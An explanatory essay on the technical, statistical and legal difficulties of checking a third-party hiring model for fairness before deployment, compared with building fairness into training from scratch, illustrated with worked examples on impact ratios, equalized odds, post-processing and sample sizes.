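# Why pre-deployment fairness checks on models trained by third parties are harder than fair training from scratch

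## What a fairness check measures, and what the builder of a model has that an auditor lacks

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science, with a large legal literature, that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently and how to correct them when they do. Much of the technical work is written for people who are building a model and can change it. Many organisations instead buy or license a model that somebody else trained, and have to judge it from outside. In hiring, for example, over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), and many of them buy from the same few vendors.

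Suppose an employer is considering a model that reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. A software company, the *provider*, trained the model on CVs and past hiring decisions that the employer has never seen. The employer is the *deployer*, since it would use the model on its own applicants. The *auditor* is whoever tests the model for unequal treatment, whether the employer's own staff, a firm it hires, a regulator or an outside researcher. A *pre-deployment fairness check* is such a test done before the model screens any real applicant. The alternative is *fair training from scratch*, in which one party controls the data, the training objective and the outputs, and can apply fairness measures to any of them.

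### Measures that need only decisions

Suppose the auditor runs the model on 2,000 past applications, half from women and half from men, and the model selects 300 of the women (30%) and 400 of the men (40%). The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between these selection rates, 10 percentage points. The *impact ratio* is one group's rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, here 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. To compute either figure, the auditor needs the model's decisions and each applicant's sex, which is the *protected attribute* in this test, but doesn't need to know whether the decisions were good.

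Under the four-fifths rule, which US employment regulators have long used, an impact ratio below 0.8 may prompt an investigation. The ratio in the example is below 0.8. The guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), as Bommasani and colleagues apply it, also requires the difference to be statistically significant, meaning that the gap divided by its standard error must be at least 1.96. For the 2,000 applications, this value is 0.10/0.0213, or about 4.7. With the same rates among only 100 women and 100 men, it would be about 1.5, which is not significant. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), a paper on recruitment models, describes the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb because a low ratio suggests discrimination but does not demonstrate it.

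The rule's legal basis is also changing. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* said the White House was already reviewing the proposal. The impact ratio is also used outside the guidelines. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit of a hiring tool before its first use and every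 year after, and Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list impact ratios by sex and race among the figures the audit must contain.

An impact ratio depends on both the model and the pool of applicants, so a ratio pooled across many employers can hide adverse impact at individual positions. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. (Its models score applicants on how they play assessment games, not on their CVs, but the commercial arrangement is the same.) Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When positions were examined separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even after a correction for the number of tests.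 About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. An employer that receives only a pooled ratio from a provider therefore does not know the ratio for its own vacancies.

A name-swap test also needs only the model's outputs. The auditor submits the same CV twice, changing only the name, and counts how often the recommendation changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a name-swap benchmark for AI agents, treats a changed recommendation as evidence about the logic of the decision, and as a complement to the impact ratio. The two measures can give different results, since a model that ignores names may still select fewer women because it marks down some activity that women list more often.

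### Measures that also need true outcomes

*Equalized odds* is the condition that a model's true positive rate and false positive rate are the same in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it partly out of dissatisfaction with demographic parity. For the CV model, the true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. The same 300 and 400 selections can satisfy the condition or break it, depending on facts about the applicants that the decisions do not contain:

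| | Qualified applicants selected | Unqualified applicants selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** women | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 300 |
| **Case A:** men | 360 of 600 (60%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 400 |
| **Case B:** women | 250 of 500 (50%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 300 |
| **Case B:** men | 350 of 500 (70%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 400 |

The demographic parity gap is 10 points in both cases, but the model in Case A satisfies equalized odds exactly, while in Case B a qualified woman has a 50% chance of selection and a qualified man 70%. Case A also illustrates an objection that Hardt and colleagues raise to demographic parity, which is that a perfect model can fail it. A model that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would take 400 women and 600 men, for an impact ratio of 0.67. They also object that an employer can meet demographic parity by choosing qualified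 men and then filling the women's quota carelessly.

A weaker condition, equal opportunity, compares only true positive rates. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the difference between those rates to audit applicant tracking systems. This also requires a true label for every applicant.

True labels are hard to get in hiring because an employer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them. Past managers' ratings can be used instead, but they may carry the bias that the auditor is looking for. Builders can face the same problem. To train each model, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in the role as substitutes for known successes and random profiles from its database as substitutes for known failures. Group membership can also be missing. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race.

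### Where a builder can act, and what is left to a buyer

Someone who builds a model can change the data, the training objective or the outputs. In the data, the builder can give more weight to examples from an under-represented group, relabel past decisions that look discriminatory, or collect more examples. Ordinary training searches for the model with the fewest or least serious errors, and the builder can add a fairness constraint that restricts the search to models whose gap between groups stays under a chosen limit. After training, the builder can use *post-processing* to adjust the model's scores or thresholds. For example, if the CV model selects everyone who scores above 0.5, post-processing might keep that threshold for men and lower it to 0.46 for women.

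This division is a simplification. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) count many more consequential choices, beginning with whether to build a model at all and what it should predict. A CV-screening model that predicts whom past managers hired will reproduce their preferences, and a builder who notices this can choose another target and retrain. Black and colleagues argue that such changes address the cause of a disparity, which enforcing a fairness metric on a finished system often leaves in place.

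The employer that receives a finished model lacks nearly all of this. It may have some influence over the data (the clients of pymetrics chose which employees would serve as the examples of success), but in general it has only the model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues showed how to derive a new decision rule from any trained model's score and the applicant's group, without retraining the model or having access to the underlying features. To set the rule, however, the employer needs a sample of applicants with known scores, groups and true outcomes. If the provider supplies only a yes or no, the employer can still apply a cruder version, which overturns some share of the recommendations at random.

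The best evidence on how much a buyer loses by having only post-processing is fairly encouraging. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using ordinary learning methods and several that build fairness into the data or the objective. On each dataset they picked the model that was most accurate once they had lifted any fairness constraint, then varied its thresholds by group. At every level of error-rate disparity, the adjusted model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others.

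The employer can apply these findings only partly, because Cruz and Hardt tested their method on tables, mostly from the US census, and not on text such as CVs. Their method also starts from the best model available, whereas a buyer starts from whatever the provider sells.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which post-processing fails badly. In a numerical version of it, half of all applicants are qualified. An applicant's group matches the right answer 95% of the time. A legitimate feature, such as a work sample, matches it 90% of the time, regardless of group, among both qualified and unqualified applicants. A model trained only to minimize errors uses group alone and ignores the work sample. Post-processing then has only group to work with, so the only rules that satisfy equalized odds treat everyone alike and are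 wrong half the time. If the builder had imposed equalized odds during training, the model would have used the work sample and been wrong 10% of the time. The experiments of Cruz and Hardt suggest that such cases are rare in tabular data, but a buyer cannot tell from the outputs alone what useful information the training discarded.

Post-processing can also raise legal problems, since it usually applies different thresholds to different groups. Black and colleagues describe the case of Upstart, a consumer lender that agreed in 2020 with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to an investigation of its lending model. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They set aside the fairness techniques in the research literature, apparently out of concern over using race to influence the model's behaviour,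 and instead built versions of the model on different subsets of its features. One version was less discriminatory and somewhat less accurate. By the time the investigation ended, Upstart had already updated its model. A deployer could not have built these alternative versions without the provider.

Control over training does not guarantee a fair result, though. The adverse impact in the pymetrics data arose even though the company set out to debias every model it produced. Black and colleagues also asked 37 graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine learning course, to trace a harm to its source in how a model was built and to propose a fix. The students had trouble with both tasks. One group attributed disparities against Black families in child welfare scores to a race variable with too few categories, which could not plausibly have caused them.

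### What an auditor can see

Remedies aside, the auditor may also know much less about the model than its builder does. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish levels of access that have become standard terms:

| Access | What the auditor sees | For the CV-screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | A recommendation for each CV submitted |
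| Grey-box | The same, plus partial internal information | The score behind each recommendation |
| White-box | The weights and internal activations | Whether the model internally encodes an applicant's sex |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | The CVs and hiring decisions behind the model, and the provider's own bias tests |

Outside-the-box access does not come with the other levels of access. An auditor who holds every weight of the CV model still cannot inspect the CVs it was trained on. Cen and Alur also point out that the same training data can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who sees only the data cannot conclude how the finished model behaves. Information about development mainly helps an auditor decide what to test. For example, an auditor who learns that the provider had an unrepresentative group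 of people rate CVs to create training labels knows which biases to test for.

For some measures, the buyer is at almost no disadvantage. Cen and Alur observe that Local Law 144 concerns outcomes and that its metrics are rates, so an auditor with a suitable sample of applicants may need only black-box access to estimate them. The employer in the example could compute its ratio of 0.75 as well as the provider could, and perhaps better, because it holds the applications from its own vacancies. But it could not learn from that calculation why the ratio is 0.75 or whether the provider took reasonable care. Researchers disagree about what level of access is enough for audits in general.

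### The comparison

A builder and an auditor differ in the information they have, the remedies available to them after a bad result, and the cooperation they can expect. A builder can ask colleagues for the training data or a retrained model, while an auditor has to ask a company with trade secrets to protect and a product to sell. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit outside access unless the law requires them to grant it, and warn that a developer who knows the test can change the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the flaw. Cen and Alur argue that a provider has a reason to volunteer evidence when the law makes it prove that its model is fair, but not when the law makes the auditor prove that the model is unfair.

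Most deployers could not train a model from scratch because they lack the staff and usually the data. The employers in the pymetrics records averaged about 27,000 applications each over four years, while the vendor had more than four million. For these deployers, fair training from scratch is a benchmark for how hard the check is, and the comparison alone doesn't show which option they should choose. A model that an employer built badly on its own few thousand CVs could easily be less fair than a bought one that is hard to verify.

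## Theory: what training can guarantee and what outputs alone can reveal

A builder can write a limit on unfairness into the training problem and then prove something about the resulting model. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used method for this. The method turns fair training into a series of ordinary training runs on weighted examples, where an error on one CV can count for more than an error on another.

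### Fairness constraints during training

The builder needs past applicants with known features, group and true label. It wants the model with the fewest errors among those that keep each group's selection rate within some small distance ε of the overall rate. Agarwal and colleagues attach a penalty to each constraint and treat the search as a game between two players, one choosing the model and the other choosing the penalties:

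1. Train an ordinary model, with the penalties cancelling each other out.
2. Measure how far each group's selection rate is from the overall rate, and raise the penalty on any constraint that the model breaks.
3. Convert the penalties into weights on the training examples, and train again.
4. Repeat until neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. The final model is a mixture of all the models trained along the way, and picks one of them at random for each decision.

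Suppose half of the applicants are women and the first CV model selects too many men. An error normally costs 1. The penalties now add 0.1 to the cost of selecting any man and take 0.1 off the cost of selecting any woman. Rejecting a qualified woman then costs 1 and selecting her costs −0.1, so her example gets a weight of 1.1, the difference between the two. The same calculation for the others gives:

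| Training example | Label | Weight in the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified woman | Select | 1.1 |
| Qualified man | Select | 0.9 |
| Unqualified woman | Reject | 0.9 |
| Unqualified man | Reject | 1.1 |

The learning algorithm needs no information about sex or fairness. It trains on the weighted examples, which push it towards selecting more women and fewer men.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that this procedure stops after a limited number of runs and that, with high probability, the result is nearly as accurate as the best fair model of the same type. For most types of model, the possible excess unfairness towards a group shrinks roughly with the square root of that group's number of training examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The proof assumes that each run finds the best model for its weights, which practical algorithms do only approximately.

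The finished model does not need an applicant's group as an input, which matters legally. But the builder has to retrain many times on the original data, which a deployer with only the finished model cannot do.

### Releasing a model only if it passes a test

A bound on how fast unfairness shrinks does not establish whether a particular model is under the limit. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed "Seldonian" algorithms that give this assurance. The user chooses a measure of unfairness g, defined so that g ≤ 0 is acceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure δ. The algorithm must then satisfy Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for the model it returns.

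The algorithm splits the data in two and uses one part to choose a single candidate model, aiming for one that is accurate and likely to pass the fairness test. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness using the other part, which was not used to choose the candidate. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

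For example, suppose the limit on the demographic parity gap is 10 percentage points and δ is 5%. The candidate selects 35% of 1,000 women and 38% of 1,000 men in the test data. The observed gap is 3 points, the upper bound is about 7, and the model passes. With the same rates among only 100 women and 100 men, the upper bound is about 16 points and the algorithm returns nothing, even though the observed gap is identical. (These bounds use a normal approximation. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian", because its guarantee is only approximate.)

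The guarantee also depends on not trying again with the same test data after a failure. If each of 20 unfair models had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses the same kind of test and stops after one failure for this reason.

Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the average errors for the two sexes within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. A second experiment predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, and enforced five definitions of fairness one at a time. Only the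 Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five. An implementation of the reductions method violated at least one, so its theoretical guarantee did not ensure that every model it produced stayed within the limit.

An employer could run the same final test on a CV model it is considering buying, since the test needs only the model's decisions on fresh data, each applicant's group and, for some measures, outcomes. But the employer has no part in the earlier step of choosing a candidate model that is likely to pass. If the model fails, a builder can collect more data and train another, while the employer has to reject it or try to correct it from outside.

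*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets a user restrain a new model without access to its training, by blending it with an older decision rule whose risk the user already knows. Records of the older rule's decisions determine how far the blend may move towards the new model. The user needs the probabilities that both the model and the older rule assign to a decision, which black-box access may not provide. The paper's experiments covered medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, so it is unclear how well the method would control differences between groups.

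### Two explanations for the same outputs

Demographic parity and equalized odds use only each applicant's group, true outcome and score. Hardt and colleagues call fairness tests with this restriction *oblivious*, and they construct two situations that no oblivious test can tell apart, even if the auditor has unlimited data of these three kinds.

In Scenario I, each applicant's group, A, is +1 or −1, with half of the applicants in each. About 88% of the +1 group and 12% of the −1 group will repay. The lender observes each applicant's financial activity, X₂, which is +1 for people who will repay and −1 for people who won't, plus random noise. The lender also observes the language spoken at home, which reveals the group exactly. The most accurate score is X₂ + A, which adds a point for the +1 group and subtracts a point for the −1 group.

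In Scenario II, income (X₃) determines the chance of repayment and group makes no further difference, so the most accurate score is X₃. The +1 group has higher incomes on average.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of incomes so that scores are distributed the same way in both scenarios. Within the +1 group, for instance, 88% of scores come from a bell curve centred on 2 and 12% from one centred on 0. The chance of repayment at a given score R is also the same in both scenarios, at 1/(1 + e^(−2R)). The joint distribution of group, outcome and score is therefore identical.

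An applicant from the +1 group with a score of 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying. In Scenario I, this applicant's financial activity is −0.5, and someone from the other group with the same financial activity gets a score of −1.5, or a 5% chance. In Scenario II, someone from the other group with the same income also gets 0.5. Hardt and colleagues describe the Scenario I score as a kind of profiling, while the Scenario II score does not seem directly discriminatory.

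Equalized odds fails by the same amount in both scenarios, and the correction in both is to subtract A from the score. In Scenario I this removes the bonus for belonging to a group, but in Scenario II it gives two people with equal incomes scores two points apart. An auditor who has only the joint distribution does not know which effect the correction would have.

Seeing the feature values hardly helps, because one can construct a dataset with all three features, where X₃ is the sum of X₂ and A, that fits either story. Telling the two stories apart requires knowing what the features mean and how they arose. A builder usually knows more about this because it chose the features, but one that bought its data from a broker might know little more than the auditor.

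The result also applies only to oblivious tests, not to black-box access in general. An auditor who can choose the inputs can change the language and hold everything else fixed. In Scenario I, the score would then move by two points. Name-swap tests use the same method. This method would fail if the provider had already combined language and financial activity into one index and the auditor could vary only the index.

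### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

A model can select men and women at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates, and still treat Black women badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which a population is evenly split by race and sex, and a model selects all Black men, all white women and nobody else. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but the model selects no Black women.

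An auditor can check all four combinations of two yes-or-no attributes, but d such attributes have 2^d combinations. If a subgroup can be everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above a cutoff, there are infinitely many possible subgroups. The difficulty is computational, since the amount of data needed grows fairly slowly. This is partly because Kearns and colleagues multiply a subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so tiny subgroups count for little.

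To see why, suppose the CV model selects half of all applicants but only 30% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of them. The selection rate for everyone else is then 55%. Someone who guesses "rejected" for the subgroup and "selected" for everyone else is right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Conversely, a rule that predicts the model's decisions from protected attributes better than chance picks out a subgroup with an unusual selection rate. So finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to finding a simple rule that beats guessing on noisy data, a problem learning theorists call weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm solves it in every case, even for rules like "female, over 50 and disabled".

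Later work has shown that the search remains hard even on well-behaved data, not just in worst cases that might be contrived. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proved this for attributes that follow a normal distribution. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended the result to the simplest weighted-sum subgroups, which each contain exactly half the population. If a standard cryptographic problem called Learning With Errors is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a subgroup treated even a small fraction as badly as the worst one.

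The builder faces the same problem, so this does not prove that auditing is harder than fair training. The training method of Kearns and colleagues is again a game, now between a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Auditor searches for the subgroup that the current model treats worst, and the Learner adjusts the model in response. Each round therefore includes an audit, and the proof that the method works assumes a subroutine that can solve the hard search. Huang and Juba note that several earlier papers found that learning a fair classifier is computationally equivalent to auditing one.

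When there are only two groups to compare, the auditor has an easier job than the builder. An auditor can measure equalized odds by counting, whereas Woodworth and colleagues proved that finding the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds is intractable in the worst case. But a builder, unlike an auditor, can make the task easier by accepting a less accurate model. For example, a model that gives every applicant the same decision satisfies equalized odds for every subgroup, though it is useless for hiring.

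In practice, both trainers and auditors can use imperfect search methods. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for badly treated subgroups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. They trained models that approximately equalized false positive rates across these subgroups. Their auditor sees only protected attributes, decisions and true outcomes, not the other features the model uses. But an unfairly treated subgroup may still exist even if such a search finds none.

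### Correcting a finished model

If the check finds a problem and the provider won't retrain the model, the deployer can only post-process the model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues describe how to do this for equalized odds. For each group, the deployer plots the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold as a curve, then looks for a pair of rates that every group can reach. If no single threshold gives a group that pair, the deployer chooses randomly between two thresholds with fixed probabilities. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match, so one fixed threshold per group is enough.

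In Case B of the earlier table, the model selected 50% of qualified women but 70% of qualified men. If the provider supplies only a yes or no for each applicant, the most accurate correction accepts the model's decisions on women. For men, it randomly overturns 30% of the recommendations and 3.3% of the rejections. This lowers qualified men's chance of selection to 50% and keeps the false positive rate at 10%. Errors rise from 500 to 600 among the 2,000 applicants, and no more qualified women get interviews, because the deployer cannot make the model better at recognising them using only its yes-or-no decisions.

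The accuracy lost in this correction depends on the score the provider supplies. Hardt and colleagues proved that the corrected model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible fair model by at most 2√2 times the distance between the supplied score and the ideal one. This distance is the largest difference between the two scores' distributions within any combination of group and outcome. At a distance of 0.02, the excess is at most about 6 percentage points, but a buyer can't calculate the bound because it doesn't know the ideal score.

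In the example from Woodworth and colleagues in which post-processing did no better than chance, the original model had ignored a useful work sample. Woodworth and colleagues show that supplying a well-trained score instead of a yes or no may not prevent this if the provider restricts itself to simple models. A linear model limited to one feature still uses group membership, and its corrected version has a squared error of 0.25, the same as constant guessing, while a fair model using the work sample would have an error of 0.09. They conclude that fairness generally has to enter during training, though their own procedure ends with a post-processing step on fresh data.

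Early experiments seemed to support this. On four datasets in 2018, the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues matched or beat post-processing, which removed the disparities but sometimes made more errors. Cruz and Hardt's much larger experiments favoured post-processing, and they argue that two flaws had distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers had compared methods built on underlying models of different quality, and had held post-processing to exact equality while allowing other methods some slack. To correct for the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt reset each fairness-trained model's thresholds for accuracy alone, which they call "unprocessing", to show how good its underlying scores were. For the second, they wrote a version of post-processing that can aim at any chosen level of disparity. Their explanation for post-processing's success is that modern methods probably produce nearly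 ideal scores on tabular data, and Hardt and colleagues' bound is small when scores are nearly ideal.

Later work mostly supports them. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies techniques from fair training to a finished model's predictions and reports almost exactly the same performance as applying them during training. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the older view that constraints during training typically give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

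Post-processing can also make a model less fair. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one widely used threshold tool in eight evaluations, including credit, healthcare and education. The tool reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the original demographic parity gap was above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was below 5. Four cases are too few to support a general rule, but a deployer with a nearly fair model should probably leave its thresholds unchanged. All five failures among the high-disparity cases reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on held-out data. Setting thresholds on the model's training data should be less of a problem for deployers than for builders, since a deployer would normally use data from its own applicants, whom the model has not seen.

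The legal risk of setting thresholds by group may matter more than the loss of accuracy, since Black and colleagues report that regulators have dismissed such techniques because of restrictions on using protected attributes in decisions. Some versions of post-processing do not use the attribute at decision time. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) gives one that keeps unfairness below a chosen level with high probability, a guarantee much like the Seldonian one. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) compares post-processing with and without the attribute and finds that knowing it generally gives better accuracy and, in most cases, a fairer result after correction. Without the attribute, the method has to predict each person's group from other features, and a court might not see much difference between using an applicant's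 sex and guessing it from the CV.

Training under a fairness constraint is not clearly legally safe either, because Black and colleagues list changes to the training procedure among the techniques regulators have rejected. They see less legal risk in building several models and using protected attributes only to compare them, as in the Upstart investigation. A deployer can compare models from competing providers in the same way, if enough providers agree to be tested.

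## Statistics: how much test data a check needs, and whether it is independent

Testing a provider's model, or comparing it with a competitor's, requires a sample of applicants. The gap in selection rates in that sample differs by chance from the gap among all the applicants the model will later screen. In the running example, the CV model selected 30% of women and 40% of men. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around that 10-point gap is about ±4 points. With 100 in each group, it is about ±13 points, so it includes zero.

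### How many people a check needs

For selection rates near 50%, the usual formula for the number of people per group is n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ², where Δ is the gap the auditor wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. Halving the gap takes four times as many people:

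| Gap to detect | People needed per group | Random applicants needed to find that many from a group that makes up 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 2,000 |
| 10 points | 390 | 7,800 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 31,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 196,000 |

The last column somewhat overstates the data needed. An auditor who compares the small group with everyone else knows the larger group's rate almost exactly, so about 830 members of the small group, or 16,500 random applicants, are enough to detect a 5-point gap. This is still a lot for one employer. The average employer in the pymetrics data received about 27,000 applications in four years, of which a 5% group would have sent 1,350. Those applications were also spread over different positions, which need separate checks.

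Measures that use true outcomes need more data because they use only part of the sample. If one applicant in ten is qualified, finding 1,570 qualified people in each group takes 15,700 applicants per group. Even published audits can have very small groups. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a paper on the reproducibility of fairness audits, compares true positive rates by race in hospital data using 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. With rates near 50%, the confidence interval around the gap would be about ±23 percentage points.

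The sample also has to be larger if the provider must prove that the model is fair. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes that it is unfair. The paper applies the two tests to a minimum level of accuracy for every group, but they can also be applied to gaps between groups. Suppose the largest allowed gap in selection rates is 5 percentage points, and the auditor has 1,000 people per group, with selection rates near 50%. At a 5% error rate, the optimist fails a model only if the observed gap is above about 8.7 points, while the pessimist passes a model only if the gap is below about 1.3. A model with a gap between those values passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. Under the optimist's rule, a provider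 benefits from a small test because unfairness is then harder to establish. The Seldonian safety test follows the pessimist's rule.

Verdicts close to a limit can also change for reasons other than sampling. *Same Model, Different People* ran identical models under different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision, and recorded whether each passed a limit of 0.05. Of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval included the limit, 6 changed under at least one setting, while none of the other 43 did.

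### Small and overlapping groups

Testing combinations of attributes divides the sample into smaller groups. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups before counting age. Even if all the groups were the same size, having 1,570 people in each would require about 4.1 million people, nearly as many as the applications pymetrics scored for all 156 employers. If the auditor tested every group at the usual 5% level, a perfectly fair model would fail about 130 of the tests by chance.

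Some groups are so small that no result could show discrimination. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum size. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, as a hiring model easily might, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, for the data to count as evidence against the model. At that rate, 35 people picked at random would all be rejected about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), which is the conventional cut-off in one direction. If the model rejects only half of all applicants, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough.

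Ferrara and colleagues use an ordinary confidence interval when every combination of group and decision contains at least 30 people. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all rates as equally plausible and then updates on the observed counts. The auditor reports a violation only if the interval excludes zero. This helps the auditor avoid mistaking noise for bias, but a wide interval that includes zero is not evidence that the group is treated fairly.

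Himmelreich and colleagues object to the way Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the group's share of the population, because it lowers the standard for small groups, which are the ones fairness measures should protect. If the limit is 1 point, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, even from a model that is wrong about every member. The weighting can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model correctly classifies 15% of a group's members and 85% of people overall. The weighted gap is 0.7 points if the group makes up 1% of the data and 14 points if it makes up 20%, so collecting more data on the group could make the same model fail.

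These limits apply to builders as well. But a provider that serves many clients can pool their applications, and a single client can't.

### Whether the model has seen the test data

All of these calculations assume that the model was not trained on the people in the test. A model that has memorised its training data selects every training applicant labelled qualified and nobody else. On that data, it has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. It may do much worse on new applicants, especially those from groups with few training examples. Its demographic parity gap on the training data is no more informative, because it equals the gap in the training labels.

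A builder can prevent this by setting aside held-out data before training and not touching them until the final test. An auditor who downloads a public test set, or receives one from the provider, usually cannot confirm that the provider did the same. (A company that builds its CV model on top of somebody else's language model is in a similar position, because it controls only the last stage of training.)

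The public datasets that fairness researchers use are a particular worry for language models, which may have trained on them. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found in *Elephants Never Forget* that language models had memorised many popular tables word for word, and performed better on datasets seen in training than on datasets released afterwards. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) rates Adult and German Credit, two standard fairness datasets, as having a high risk of contamination. None of the five papers it reviewed had checked for contamination.

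Testing from outside whether a model has seen a dataset is unreliable. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied the memorisation tests of Bordt and colleagues to several other models, and almost none could reproduce any of the Adult dataset. The models may still have seen it, since a model can learn from a dataset without being able to reproduce it. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, one model completed 182 of 250 rows correctly and another completed 5, and the tests include no rule for how many correct rows indicate contamination.

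More elaborate statistical methods have also done poorly. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 language models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 tests. The method that did best on small datasets looks for signs that the suspect data are more familiar to the model than a reference set it has certainly not seen. With a well-matched reference set it was right in 28 of 32 tests, but it raised false alarms when the two sets differed in other ways. It is of little use for a fairness check, because an auditor who has a well-matched set of unseen applicants, and knows their groups, can test the model on them directly.

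The employer's own recent applications are usually the best source of an independent test set. They come from the population that the employer intends to screen, and if they arrived after the provider finished training, the model cannot have learned from them. But Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways a model can gain an unearned advantage on a test, and keeping the test set private prevents only one. Even with a private test set, the model may have trained on public material used to write the test items, such as applicants' online professional profiles. An AI agent with web access might also find the answers during the test.

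Collecting fresh data also takes time and money. The employer has to wait for enough applications, record each applicant's group, and find out who was qualified if the measure requires it. The employer may also be able to use the data only once, because after the auditor sends the applications to the provider's servers, only a promise or a contract stops the provider from training the next version on them.

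### When the auditor does not know people's groups

When race is missing, as it was for most applicants in the pymetrics data, an auditor can exclude the applicants whose race is unknown, but this shrinks the sample and assumes that those who disclosed their race are typical of the rest. The auditor can instead infer race. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The method then gives a two-thirds probability that the applicant is Black. It assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

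Errors in the auditor's guesses about applicants' race distort the measured gap in selection rates. Suppose a model selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, and that one in five people in each inferred group belongs to the other. If the mistakes are random, the auditor measures 32% and 38%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, to 0.84, which passes.

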